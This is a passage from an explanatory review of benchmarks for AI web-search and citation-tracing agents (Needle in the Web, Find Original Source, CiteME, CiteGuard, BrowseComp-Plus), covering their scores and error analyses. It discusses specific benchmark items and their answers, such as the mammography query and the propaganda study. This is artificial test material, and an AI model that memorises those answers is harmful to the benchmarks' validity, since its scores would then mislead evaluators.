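A bigger problem is that the count includes only pages that agents found and returned, so a query that no system solved adds nothing to it, however many valid pages exist. Unsolved queries probably don't have many easily found alternatives, because each one would have given the agents another chance to succeed. But they may well have alternatives that are as hard to find as the target.

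The count also leaves out copies. The judge treats any page that contains all three original claims as a match with the target, so a CNN story republished elsewhere does not count as an alternative. The count leaves out many encyclopedia entries for the same reason. Wang and colleagues give the address of Wikipedia's Simple English edition, which has shorter articles in basic English, and the main edition's article on the same subject will often contain the same facts.

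If DeepResearcher's notes are right, the study and the news article about it are both valid pages for the mammography query, and there are copies of the study at other addresses. News sites often summarise research papers, so other arXiv queries probably have more than one valid page too.

*AutoResearchBench* checks more carefully that each question has only one answer. Xiong and colleagues tested each question against the collection as they wrote it and removed any clue that wasn't needed to isolate the target. Agents and human annotators then repeatedly tried to solve the question, which stayed in the benchmark only if they could rule out the plausible alternatives. Such checks are feasible in a fixed collection but not across the whole web.

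Extra valid pages do little harm to the scores in *Needle in the Web*, because the judge accepts them.

### Do people search like this?

Wang and colleagues argue that their queries reflect how people really search. Many real queries are vague because users have only an incomplete idea of what they want, like the reader who half remembers the article about the rhino fossil. Wang and colleagues think that combining several broad impressions lets people find a page again without the exact keywords.

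Research on "tip-of-the-tongue" searches, in which people look for something they can't name, supports part of this. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) describes searchers as recalling an item's peripheral attributes instead of its central identifiers. Such searches are common enough that online communities exist to answer them, and *'It's on the Tip of My Tongue'* (2022) takes these communities as a sign that search systems can't answer them.

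But the requests people post are quite different from three short criteria. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (2026), they are long and mix facts about the item with memories of when and where the person came across it. They also contain expressions of doubt, comparisons, things the item is not, and false memories. For example, someone might ask for a film with Tom Hanks when the actor was Bill Paxton.

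In *Needle in the Web*, the target page should meet every criterion in the query, because the final check removes queries where it doesn't. An agent can therefore safely reject any page that fails a criterion. Real users' requests are harder in this respect, because a user may misremember a detail, and the same strategy could then reject the right page.

The hard queries are less realistic because they consist of the three facts least related to the article's subject. Someone who remembers that an article mentioned calcifications would nearly always remember that it was about mammograms too, and would include that in the search. The easy queries are probably closer to what people would type when they half-remember an article, so GPT-4o's 59% on those is a better guide to how well it would do for them than its 12% on the hard queries.

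Wang and colleagues call their task "fuzzy exploratory search", but the name doesn't fit very well. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which an exploratory search takes several queries, involves reading several documents, and often requires the searcher to work out what is relevant along the way. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, which fits this definition, a user wants to learn more about SpaceX's rockets and refines the request after seeing some results. But the benchmark's queries are fixed from the start, and a single page completes each search. The agent also can't ask the user anything, whereas *DETOUR* (2026), a benchmark for half-remembered items, encourages follow-up questions.

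The choice of websites also limits the results. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that social media, highly interactive sites and non-English pages are underrepresented.

Someone checking a statement also usually has the details that masking hides. A reader who doubts that the Ostmere ferry carried 182,000 passengers in 2023 can search for the name, the number and the year. That makes it easier to find pages that repeat the claim, but the reader may still not know which page published it first.

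## Tracing a claim to its original source

Bosse and colleagues test whether agents can trace a claim, such as a travel website's figure of 182,000 ferry passengers, to its original source. This task, Find Original Source, is one of eight in their benchmark. About 40% of the benchmark's questions come from the AI-assisted research that their employer, FutureSearch, does for clients.

### The definition of an original source

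The agent's instructions define a source as original if nobody can trace its relevant information back to another web address, whether the source links to that address or just took the information from it. The travel website is therefore not original, even if it never mentions the newspaper it copied.

A research paper can cite sixty others and still be the original source of its own results, because only the claim being traced has to originate there.

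Bosse and colleagues give the agent two examples. For a recent Ukrainian advance, the original source is the Reuters article that announced it, not a blog post about it. If Reuters is reporting a US government announcement, the original source is probably a page on a government website.

### From a news report to the study behind it

One of the claims comes from the *Economic Times*, an Indian newspaper. According to the article, researchers studied more than 8,000 US adults and found that AI-generated propaganda is almost as effective and persuasive as real propaganda.

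The newspaper can't be the original source, because the claim mentions a study. The article may well name it. If not, the agent can look for other coverage. Vice's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing* gives the journal (PNAS Nexus), the researchers' universities (Georgetown and Stanford) and the language model they tested (OpenAI's GPT-3). With those details, an agent should be able to find the study, *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* The researchers ran the survey experiment themselves, so their paper is the original source. For published papers, the agent should return the DOI, a permanent address that publishers assign to each paper.

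Near the end of the search, an agent could mistake at least two other documents for the original source. Stanford's website has a page with the study's abstract, under the study's title. *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same website, presents the same experiment and also uses the study's title. The brief is harder to rule out because the researchers wrote it themselves, but it came out in September 2024, months after the study, and restates results the journal had already published.

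News outlets also changed the claim. According to the abstract of *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, GPT-3 wrote highly persuasive text, and when a person edited the model's instructions or picked its best output, the text was as persuasive as the real propaganda "under certain conditions". The *Economic Times* reported that the text was "almost as" persuasive, and Vice that it was "just as" persuasive.

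The newspaper's wording doesn't appear in the abstract, so an agent that looks for it there might reject the right paper. The abstract's description of the experiment also mentions US respondents without giving their number, so the agent has to open the full paper to confirm the 8,000.

### Hard cases

The definition works well for the propaganda study, but some other cases are less clear.

If an official tells a Reuters reporter something by phone, the resulting article is the original source because it isn't based on another web page. If the official's ministry posts the same statement an hour later, the article is still the original source under a strict reading of the definition, since Reuters didn't get its information from the ministry's page. But most people checking the claim would prefer the ministry's page, and a fair marker would probably accept both.

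A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors post before a journal has reviewed it. The preprint usually appears first, but it would be odd to call it the source of the journal version's results, since the same people wrote both. Bosse and colleagues avoid having to decide which version is the original by asking for a DOI where possible, which usually favours the journal version. That could be the wrong choice if the authors corrected a number during review, because a newspaper that quoted the old number can only have got it from the preprint.

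A figure is even harder to trace when many pages repeat it and none gives a source. If forty websites say that the average person loses nine umbrellas in a lifetime, at most a few of them can have made the figure up, and the rest must have copied it. But an agent can't tell which ones did. Publication dates help a little, but websites often change them, and the first page to publish the figure may no longer exist.

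"Cannot be traced" is also ambiguous here. If it means that no earlier page exists, one of the forty may be original. If it means that nobody can find an earlier page, all forty might qualify, which is absurd.

The agent may report that it couldn't find the original source. In the umbrella example, this is probably the most useful answer, because it tells the user that the figure has no known basis. But the published scoring rule for this task mentions only a list of accepted addresses, with no credit for such an answer.

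The ferry figure is a different problem because the newspaper took its information from the annual report but changed the number. The newspaper is the better answer because it contains the excerpt the agent has to return and the report doesn't, although the report might seem to be the original source under the definition. A user would surely want to hear about the report as well.

### An impossible source

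The agent has to decide at each page whether it has found the original source or needs to keep looking, and it can easily stop at a page that only repeats the claim.

Bosse and colleagues describe a worse mistake by an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agent concluded that a document was the original source of a claim, although a little thought about the organisation behind the document would have shown that this was practically impossible. They don't name the document or the organisation.

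The agent missed a check that is often easy, which is to ask who was in a position to know the fact first. A travel website doesn't count ferry passengers, so it must have got its figure elsewhere. The claim about clicks on phishing links must come from someone who can monitor many users, such as a security company. If the agent finds that claim on a general news site, it should keep looking for the original source.

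Bosse and colleagues treat this as one case of a broader error, in which an agent wrongly decides it has found the right answer. They estimate that such errors cause perhaps 5–10% of failures in the best models of the time, and more in older or smaller ones.

### The frozen web

A test that runs on the live internet changes over time. The original source may disappear, or someone may publish an article that traces the claim and reveals the answer. Bosse and colleagues therefore built RetroSearch, a fixed set of stored pages that agents search and read instead of the live web.

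A program built the collection of saved pages by searching for background on each question, using what it found to generate more specific searches, and saving the pages that came up. The researchers deliberately didn't use an agent for this, because the collection might have favoured agents that search in a similar way. For Find Original Source, the program saved between about 15,000 and 63,000 pages per claim, with a median of 38,518. That is more than twice the median for Find Number, where the agent only has to find a reliable figure.

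When an agent searches, RetroSearch sends the query to Google through a commercial service and removes every result it has no stored copy of. A small language model then writes a new snippet for each remaining page from its first 5,096 characters, and the agent gets the results in Google's usual format. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, fills some of the gaps. But most news sites block its crawler, which is a drawback because tracing a claim often means going through news articles.

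The pages are frozen, but their ranking still comes from live Google results. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the order of these results could influence the agents, though they expect the effect to be small. The effect could grow over time, because if Google stops listing a page, an agent can no longer find it by searching, even though RetroSearch still has a copy.

Every agent fails if the collection lacks the original source. A question gets easier if misleading pages are missing, because agents have fewer chances to go wrong. Bosse and colleagues consider missing misleading pages especially important, because the many paths to wrong answers are harder to predict than the path to the right one. In tracing, the wrong answers are mostly pages that repeat the claim, and collecting them all would be hard.

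The snippets may also make sources harder to find. Google often shows the passage that matches the query, whereas a snippet based on the start of a page won't show a statistic from the middle of a long report. Agents couldn't click on links, though they could open an address they had read. Freezing the web doesn't prevent newer models from learning about later events in training.

In 2025, Bosse and colleagues ran 11 agents on both the live and the frozen web. The scores are averages over all eight tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

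| Model | Live web | Frozen web | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
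| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 models did worse on the frozen web, and the average score fell from 0.39 to 0.35. Missing pages are the most likely reason, although chance also affects each model's difference. The ranking changed little. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the most, from fourth place to a tie for first. The frozen web therefore seems good enough for comparing models, but its scores probably understate how well they would do on the live internet.

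### Scores on the tracing task

Bosse and colleagues chart the results for each task separately, but Find Original Source has only 11 claims, so its results are very rough. The score of an agent that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The team ran each agent twice on every claim, which reduces some of the random variation between runs but doesn't add any claims. If one agent traces seven of the 11 claims and another traces five, the 18-point gap could easily be due to chance.

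They also tested commercial products, once each, on the live web. ChatGPT with o3 and web search did best overall, with high scores on every task except Gather Evidence, so it was presumably good at tracing. Every other product did consistently poorly on at least one kind of question. In a later post about the results, FutureSearch (2025) suggests that ChatGPT did well because it often double-checked its findings. FutureSearch also notes that Claude's web products apparently couldn't read PDFs at the time. That is a serious handicap in tracing, since many original sources are papers and official reports.

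### The current leaderboard

FutureSearch has continued to update the benchmark. According to FutureSearch's *evals* (2026), it had 169 questions at the last update on 10 June 2026. The table shows some of the 37 entries. The word in brackets is the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Model | Score, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high) | 0.549 |
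| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | 0.548 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 0.540 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 0.502 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 0.496 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 0.478 |
| o3 | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 0.351 |

These scores average all the kinds of task, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent traces claims. If there are still eight kinds with equal weight, an agent could improve by 16 points on Find Original Source and gain only two points overall. FutureSearch also shows results for each kind of task in a radar chart.

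Some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored five points below Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 came last, ten points below o3. FutureSearch doesn't explain why. GPT-5.4 appears only at low effort, which may have lowered its score, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher at low effort than at high (0.496 against 0.481). Opus 4.8 seems to have taken about a third fewer steps than Opus 4.6, judging by run times that FutureSearch estimates from the number of steps. Taking fewer steps can't be the whole explanation either, since Opus 4.5 also took fewer than Opus 4.6 and scored almost the same.

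Small differences in score mean little. With 169 questions, the standard error is probably three or four points, so the top four are too close to rank. Scores for the same model and setting have also changed between updates. FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy*, which covers 26 entries, lists Opus 4.6 at 0.531 and Opus 4.5 at 0.549, both at low effort. In June 2026 their scores were 0.514 and 0.537.

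The difference between 0.553 and o3's 0.51 in the 2025 paper also isn't a reliable measure of how much agents have improved. The 0.51 comes from the live web, while the leaderboard uses the frozen one. FutureSearch also warns against such comparisons because it has changed both the questions and the agent that the models run in. Those changes can affect the scores of the same models. On the frozen web, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied at 0.46 in 2025, but in June 2026 o3 had 0.452 and Gemini 0.415.

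In 2025, Bosse and colleagues estimated that a perfect agent would score about 0.8, which they thought a smart generalist with plenty of time would reach. By that measure, o3 had closed about 45% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.27, and such a person. This estimate was also made for the original 89 questions, so the ceiling could be higher or lower for the current 169.

The leaderboard also lacks the strongest recent models. FutureSearch has since tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only on forecasting questions.

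### Matching a sentence to the paper it cites

Scholars trace claims through citations, and this version of the task is easier to grade because the text already cites a source. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) uses short excerpts from machine learning papers with the citation removed, and the agent has to name the missing paper. One excerpt mentions a database of 10,297 papers from a machine learning conference between 2018 and 2022, and the agent has to find the paper that introduced it.

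Earlier collections of this kind were built automatically. Press and colleagues checked 50 excerpts from each of four and found that only 21% on average were reasonable. The others were too vague, gave the answer away, or cited a paper that wasn't evidence for any particular statement. For Press and colleagues' own benchmark, four graduate students picked excerpts by hand and kept those that at least two of them judged reasonable. Removing the 124 that GPT-4o could answer from memory in any of five attempts left 130.

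The right answer is the paper that the authors cited. That paper should support the excerpt, but the selection rules don't require it to be the first to make the claim. It often is the first, as with the database.

Twenty experts tried a sample of 100 excerpts, with a limit of two minutes per excerpt. They found the right paper 69.7% of the time and took 38 seconds on average. Five more experts repeated some of the excerpts, and in 93% of these cases at least one of the two people who tried the excerpt was right, so only a few excerpts are impossible to trace.

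Models without search did much worse, with Claude 3 Opus scoring highest at 18.5%. Press and colleagues then built CiteAgent, which can search the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, read papers and select one as its answer. It hides the paper that the excerpt came from and anything published later, because these papers either could reveal the answer or couldn't be the answer. CiteAgent scored 35.3% with GPT-4o and 61.3% with the newer o1-preview. But o1-preview scored 38.7% without any tools, so memory may account for much of its result.

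Press and colleagues examined 50 of GPT-4o's failures. In half of them, CiteAgent misunderstood the excerpt, for example by searching for an author whose name belonged to a different citation. In 32%, it stopped at a paper that roughly matched. In the remaining 18%, which are the most relevant to tracing, CiteAgent read a paper that cited the right one but returned the paper it was reading.

One excerpt in that last group is about the theoretical limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. CiteAgent found a paper that discussed work by a researcher named Hahn and noted that Hahn's work fitted the excerpt well, but it then selected that paper instead of searching for Hahn's own. An agent that returned the *Economic Times* article as the source of the propaganda claim would make the same mistake.

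### CiteGuard

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent better tools. The agent can search the full text of many papers at once, whereas CiteAgent's searches covered only titles and abstracts. It can also search for a phrase within one paper and retrieve the text around the excerpt. The table shows its accuracy on the same 130 excerpts, averaged over five runs.

| System | Correct (%) |
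|---|---|
| CiteAgent with GPT-4o | 35.4 |
| CiteGuard with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2 |
| CiteGuard with GPT-4o | 45.1 |
| CiteGuard with Qwen3 | 53.1 |
| CiteGuard with Kimi-K2 | 59.7 |
| CiteGuard with DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1 |

The best result is about level with the human experts' score, which Choi and colleagues put at 69.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had at most two minutes and saw only the excerpt, without the extra context the agents had. That context doesn't seem to matter much, though, since Kimi-K2's score fell by only two points without it. DeepSeek-R1 came out after the benchmark, so it may have seen some of the answers in training. However, Choi and colleagues read a selection of short successful runs and found none in which the agent searched directly for a paper it already knew.

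The search tools made a large difference to the scores. With Kimi-K2, CiteAgent scored 36.2%, and adding only the full-text search raised this to 57.7%. A claim often rests on a detail that a paper's abstract leaves out, such as the number of respondents in the propaganda study, and a search limited to abstracts can't find it. When Choi and colleagues replaced Semantic Scholar with arXiv's own search, which doesn't cover full text, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 68.1% to 43.1%.

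Some of the answers marked wrong were good sources. Computer science experts judged whether CiteGuard's other suggestions supported the excerpt at least as well as the original citation. Counting the suggestions they approved raises Kimi-K2's score from 59.7% to 71.6%. The higher figure is more useful to a writer who needs a citation, but it doesn't measure how often the system finds where a claim came from, because it also counts equally good papers by other people.

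CiteGuard performed worse outside computer science. Choi and colleagues collected 50 more examples, including 20 from biomedicine and 20 from physics and mathematics. With Kimi-K2, CiteGuard found 28.3% of the biomedical papers and 55.0% of those in physics and mathematics. Over all 50 examples, it beat CiteAgent by only three percentage points, 42.6% to 39.6%. Choi and colleagues suggest that citation styles differ between fields and that Semantic Scholar's coverage also limits the results.

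All the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But a new run on the original 130 excerpts would be hard to interpret because the answers have been public since 2024.

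## Errors in searching and reading

DeepResearcher found a page for the mammography query after one round of searches. Search-R1, another of the open-source agents that Wang and colleagues tested, got the same page as the top result of a search but returned nothing. Its trace contains several errors that researchers have also found in other agents.

### Writing queries

Search-R1 first searched for all three criteria together, word for word. It got general pages about AI in hospitals and breast imaging, but neither the study nor the news article about it. It then searched for each criterion separately, again word for word. The first of these searches returned the Quantum Zeitgeist article as the top result because the criterion contained "GPT-5" and "CMMD". The third was bound to fail because "Certain models further extend advances in AI for medical imaging" contains almost nothing specific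 for a search engine to match.

BrowseComp-Plus shows that a search engine can miss most of the evidence when the query is the whole question. Chen and colleagues tested several engines this way. The top 100 results from BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, contained only 4.7% of the evidence documents. The best engine, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compares embeddings instead of words, and its top 100 contained 47.7%.

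GPT-5 wrote its own queries and got a similar number of results, from about 22 searches with five results each. It found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0% with the better search engine. Some of its gain over a single pasted query comes from using names that appeared in earlier results.

Bosse and colleagues gave their agents detailed instructions for using Google, including its quotation marks and other operators. But all the leading models of early 2025 sometimes put quotation marks around a very long query. These searches returned nothing because Google looked for the exact wording. When the agents needed pages about several different things, they sometimes put all the names into one query without the word OR, so Google looked for a single page about all of them. An o3 agent repeatedly searched for the identifier of a government document that didn't exist.

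The agents also tended to keep their queries too close to the wording of the task, and rarely considered which words the document itself was likely to use. For instance, a search for the Ostmere ferry's annual report might work better with "passenger journeys" than with "carried 182,000 passengers".

Another mistake was to treat a new search as a filter on the last one. The open-source agents in *Needle in the Web* found several pages that met some of the criteria, then searched for different words to narrow those pages down. But every search covers the whole web again, so the new results were mostly unrelated. To narrow a search, the agent has to keep the useful words from the old query and add to them.

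Such errors are common even in agents trained specifically to search. *QREF* (2026) examines 1,992 batches of queries from WebSailor, an open-source search agent from 2025. About 47% of the batches had at least one of three faults, and 86% of complete runs included at least one faulty batch. Vague queries often came with near-duplicates (correlation 0.54), probably because a query without a distinctive name or number has little in it to vary. According to *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), effective agents respond to a failed search with a substantially different query rather than a slight rewording.

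### Covering the ground

Many tasks need more than one good query. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced LiveDRBench, a set of 100 tasks. In many of them, the agent is given measured properties of a material, such as a direct band gap of 3.37 eV, and must identify the material and the paper that reports them.

In 2026, Java and colleagues added an analysis of how many "necessary queries" each system issued, meaning queries in the smallest set needed to find and extract the information the task asks for. They also reported the average number of dependent queries, which follow up on earlier ones, and independent queries, which open separate lines of search.

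| System | Necessary queries covered (%) | Dependent queries | Independent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.0 | 34 | 64 |
| DeepResearcher | 53.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 52.0 | 15 | 25 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.8 | 39 | 24 |

The systems covered a little over half of the necessary queries on average. Java and colleagues conclude that breadth of search is the bottleneck. OpenAI's product fits that explanation, since it ran the most independent queries and had the best coverage. The other three systems don't fit it well. DeepResearcher covered more than Gemini with a fraction of the queries, so the choice of queries seems to matter at least as much as their number.

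The 2025 traces show a similar pattern. On 19 dataset-finding tasks, OpenAI's product visited fewer sources on average than Perplexity's (over 20, compared with over 40) but had a higher F1 score (0.55, compared with 0.41). F1 combines correctness and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's product also pursued more separate lines of search and changed course more often.

Missing half of the necessary queries is a bigger problem when tracing a claim than in *Needle in the Web*, where one lucky query can be enough. An agent that traces a claim has to follow a chain of sources. If a travel website copied the claim from a newspaper and the agent never searches for that newspaper, it can't get any further.

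### Opening pages

An agent can write a good query and still fail because the page won't load. All three open-source agents in *Needle in the Web* often got an empty response or an error message, even from widely visited sites such as CNN and arXiv. Two of them downloaded pages with simple Python programs, which miss any text that a page loads later and are blocked by many websites. The third, CognitiveKernel-Pro, used an automated browser but had the same problem.

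In Search-R1's trace, the first four searches returned 20 results, but 12 of them came without any text, so the agent could have missed relevant information. Some of those pages had probably failed to load.

Bosse and colleagues' tool tried to open pages with an automated Firefox browser, then a direct download, then a commercial service for pages that are hard to reach. Their list of failures still includes blocked pages, garbled text and missing pages. Agents can also waste steps on a page that will never load. One planned to visit OpenAI's website again after the site had blocked it.

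Tests and trace studies can both miss these failures. In tests on a frozen copy of the web, agents never encounter websites that block them. Annotators for *SearchAuditor* (2026) examined failed runs by eight agents on five benchmarks, but discarded cases in which an outside problem, such as an empty response from the search engine, kept the decisive evidence from reaching the agent. That makes sense in a study of agents' decisions, but it excludes failures that a user would notice just as much.

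### Reading fragments

Search-R1 reads only parts of pages. Its search tool splits each result page into pieces and returns only those that overlap with the search engine's snippet. From the Quantum Zeitgeist article, it received a passage full of GPT-5's scores, with nothing about how much human readers of mammograms differ. Search-R1 noted that the page met the first criterion and searched elsewhere for the other two. It never returned to the article, and it gave up after searching for the third criterion.

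DeepResearcher had opened the same article and found all three criteria in the tool's summary of it. Wang and colleagues saw other cases in which Search-R1's results included the right page but its answer didn't, and similar cases in Perplexity Sonar's intermediate steps. Seeing only fragments of a page is a bigger problem here than in question answering, where the passage that matches the query often contains the answer. An agent that must check three facts also needs to see the parts of the page that it didn't search for.

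Reading whole pages helps even in question answering. The agents in BrowseComp-Plus normally see only the first 512 tokens of each document (a token is a word or part of a word), although the documents average more than 5,000 words. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appears within the first 512 tokens of at least one document. Yet when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, even though it opened fewer than two per question. Qwen3-32B opened about one document for every four questions and gained only 1.3 points.

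An agent can misread a page even when it has the full text. Bosse and colleagues describe a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent that took the wrong economic statistic from a document that also contained the right one. They say a cursory glance would have revealed the mistake.

### Judging candidates

An agent that has found candidate pages can still choose the wrong one. Agents in *Needle in the Web* often chose a page based on its snippet, without checking the other candidates. A more recent model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro (2026), made a similar mistake in SGR-BENCH, which tests whether agents can use the filters and search forms of specialised data websites. One task required searching the Reptile Database by author, year and region, then checking each species it listed. Li and colleagues found that the model skipped the database's search form, picked species from a general search engine's snippets, and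 opened only two of the 12 species pages.

An agent may also accept a weak source when its search results include a better one. One of Bosse and colleagues' tasks asked for the highest-quality number for a statistic. Several versions were available, and one source was clearly better than the rest. An o3 agent immediately accepted a poor version, although the better source was the second result of its search. The agent that mistook a document for the original source of a claim made the same kind of error.

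Agents can also find the right answer but attach the wrong source. On the LiveDRBench tasks about materials, OpenAI's product had an F1 score of 0.74 for naming the paper and 0.50 for naming the material, but only 0.31 when both had to be right. It often gave a correct material with the wrong paper, or a correct paper with the wrong material.

### How much depends on the search engine

The search engine may cause some of these failures. Chen and colleagues separate its errors from the agent's by changing only the search engine. The table shows the accuracy of some 2025 models with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

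| Model | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 9.6 |

Every model's accuracy improved, and for three of them it more than doubled. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google, which searches the live web instead of the fixed collection. This score is between its two results in the table.

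Changing the agent improved accuracy even more than changing the search engine. A better search engine raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 21 points, but replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised it by 41 points with BM25, the weaker engine, and by 35 with the better one. Part of GPT-5's lead comes from answers it could give without searching, but with the same engine it also found 79% of the evidence, while GPT-4.1 found 37%.

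GPT-4.1 made few of its errors in reasoning about evidence it already had. It got 65% of the questions wrong when it searched with the better engine, but only 6.5% wrong when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence. About nine in ten of its errors therefore came from searching in a broad sense, which includes writing poor queries, seeing truncated documents and having to sort through distracting ones.

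However, a better search engine didn't make agents much more likely to cite the evidence they found. o3 cited 57% of the evidence it retrieved with BM25 and 60% with the better engine, while GPT-5 cited 79% with BM25 and 77% with the better engine. This share seems to depend mostly on the agent.

### Counting errors in traces

To find out how often agents make particular errors, Bosse and colleagues read many traces and listed the failures they found in the agents' thoughts, actions and observations. They then used o3 to look for these failures automatically. When asked to list any problems in a trace, o3 missed most of the real ones and reported many that weren't there. It did much better when asked about one kind of failure in one step at a time, such as whether the second thought contained invented content.

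This was so expensive that they checked only 16 to 32 traces for each of six agents. They considered three of the checks reliable enough to report, all of them about the agent's actions:

- *Invented content* means that a search or other tool call contains details that appear nowhere earlier in the trace.
- *Repeated calls* are tool calls that the agent has already made.
- *Forgotten information* means that the agent could have made a better call by using what it had already seen, for example when it searches for an article whose link it already has.

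The table gives the number of each error per step.

| Model (2024 or 2025) | Invented content | Repeated calls | Forgotten information | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.019 | 0.293 | 0.356 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.014 | 0.236 | 0.111 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.014 | 0.175 | 0.171 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.011 | 0.198 | 0.090 | 10.5 |
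| Mistral Small | 0.039 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.159 | 0.044 | 0.115 | 4.1 |

At these rates, GPT-4 Turbo forgot useful information between four and five times in a typical run. DeepSeek-R1 invented content in about one step in six, far more often than the others. It had a low rate of repeated calls, but its runs lasted only about four steps, so it had few earlier calls to repeat.

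Bosse and colleagues also suggest that thinking models are more likely to repeat themselves and non-thinking models more likely to forget. The evidence is weak because it comes from the two versions of Claude, whose rates differ by only 0.06 on each error, and a few hundred steps per version are too few to rule out chance.

They then used a linear regression to see how well the three error rates predict a run's score:

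prediction = −2.142 − 0.843 × forgotten − 0.653 × invented − 0.165 × repeated

Task scores range from 0 to 1, but this formula always gives a negative number, so it presumably predicts the score on a transformed scale. This means the coefficients aren't points lost per error, but their sizes can still be compared. Forgetting was the best predictor of low scores (p = 0.014), followed by invented content (p = 0.055). Repeated calls had no clear effect (p = 0.626), although they were the most common error in three of the six agents.

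Together, the three errors explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores (R² was 0.093 on the data used to fit the regression and 0.129 on the test data). Most of the variation must come from other things, such as the difficulty of the question or a bad choice of source. The regression also can't show that forgetting causes low scores. GPT-4 Turbo forgets the most and is the oldest of these models, so forgetting may partly be a sign of a weak model. As a better test, Bosse and colleagues propose correcting an error partway through a run, letting the agent continue from there, and checking whether its score improves.

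*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that gaps in the evidence were the most frequent error in its traces, but that runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with several of the rarer errors.

### Errors in newer models

Forgetting became much rarer between GPT-4 Turbo and the models of early 2025, while invented content stayed about as common. No one appears to have counted these errors in 2026 models. Later studies classify errors differently, but they suggest that strong agents now find the right document or website more reliably, and that more of their failures come from what they do after finding it.

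*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* covers 3,273 errors by agents answering questions from document collections. In 36% of them the agent had the wrong document, in 23% it had the right document but the wrong page, in 29% it had the right page but gave a wrong answer, and in the remaining 13% it refused to answer. Weaker models mostly refused or had the wrong document, while stronger models more often found the right page but answered incorrectly.

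*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in six agents on BrowseComp-Plus. The weaker agents would gain most from better queries, and the stronger ones from checking their answers. But the agents still made redundant searches. They found useful evidence early or not at all, and their later searches mostly returned snippets they had already seen.

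Li and colleagues examined 156 failed runs on SGR-BENCH by models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents often reached the right website but used it wrongly. In 37% of the failures they searched the wrong part of its data, and in 28% they applied the wrong criterion. Only 8% came from misreading a page. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to search a database of consumer complaints for "medical OR doctor". It searched for "medical bills OR doctors" and got 2,311 complaints instead of 585, so everything it calculated from them was wrong.

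The choice of tasks may exaggerate this pattern. Li and colleagues dropped any task on which a baseline model made no real progress, and in some of those the website itself may have been hard to find. The mix of errors also depends heavily on the benchmark. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) found that setting out in the wrong direction caused only about 6% of failures on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, but was the main cause on another benchmark.

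## Stopping early and reporting that no source exists

An agent that looks for a source can return a page or abstain, and either choice can be right or wrong.

| | The agent could have found a supporting page | The agent could not have found one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent returns a page | Right page or wrong page | Wrong page |
| Agent abstains | False abstention | Correct abstention |

Early stopping means ending a search before trying reasonable further steps. It can lead an agent to return the wrong page, for example when an agent tracing the Ostmere ferry figure returns the travel website without checking where the website got the figure. It can also cause a false abstention, for example when the agent's first search finds only timetables and it reports that no source exists. An agent can also stop early and be right by luck, since one that always abstains without searching is correct about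 every claim that has no source.

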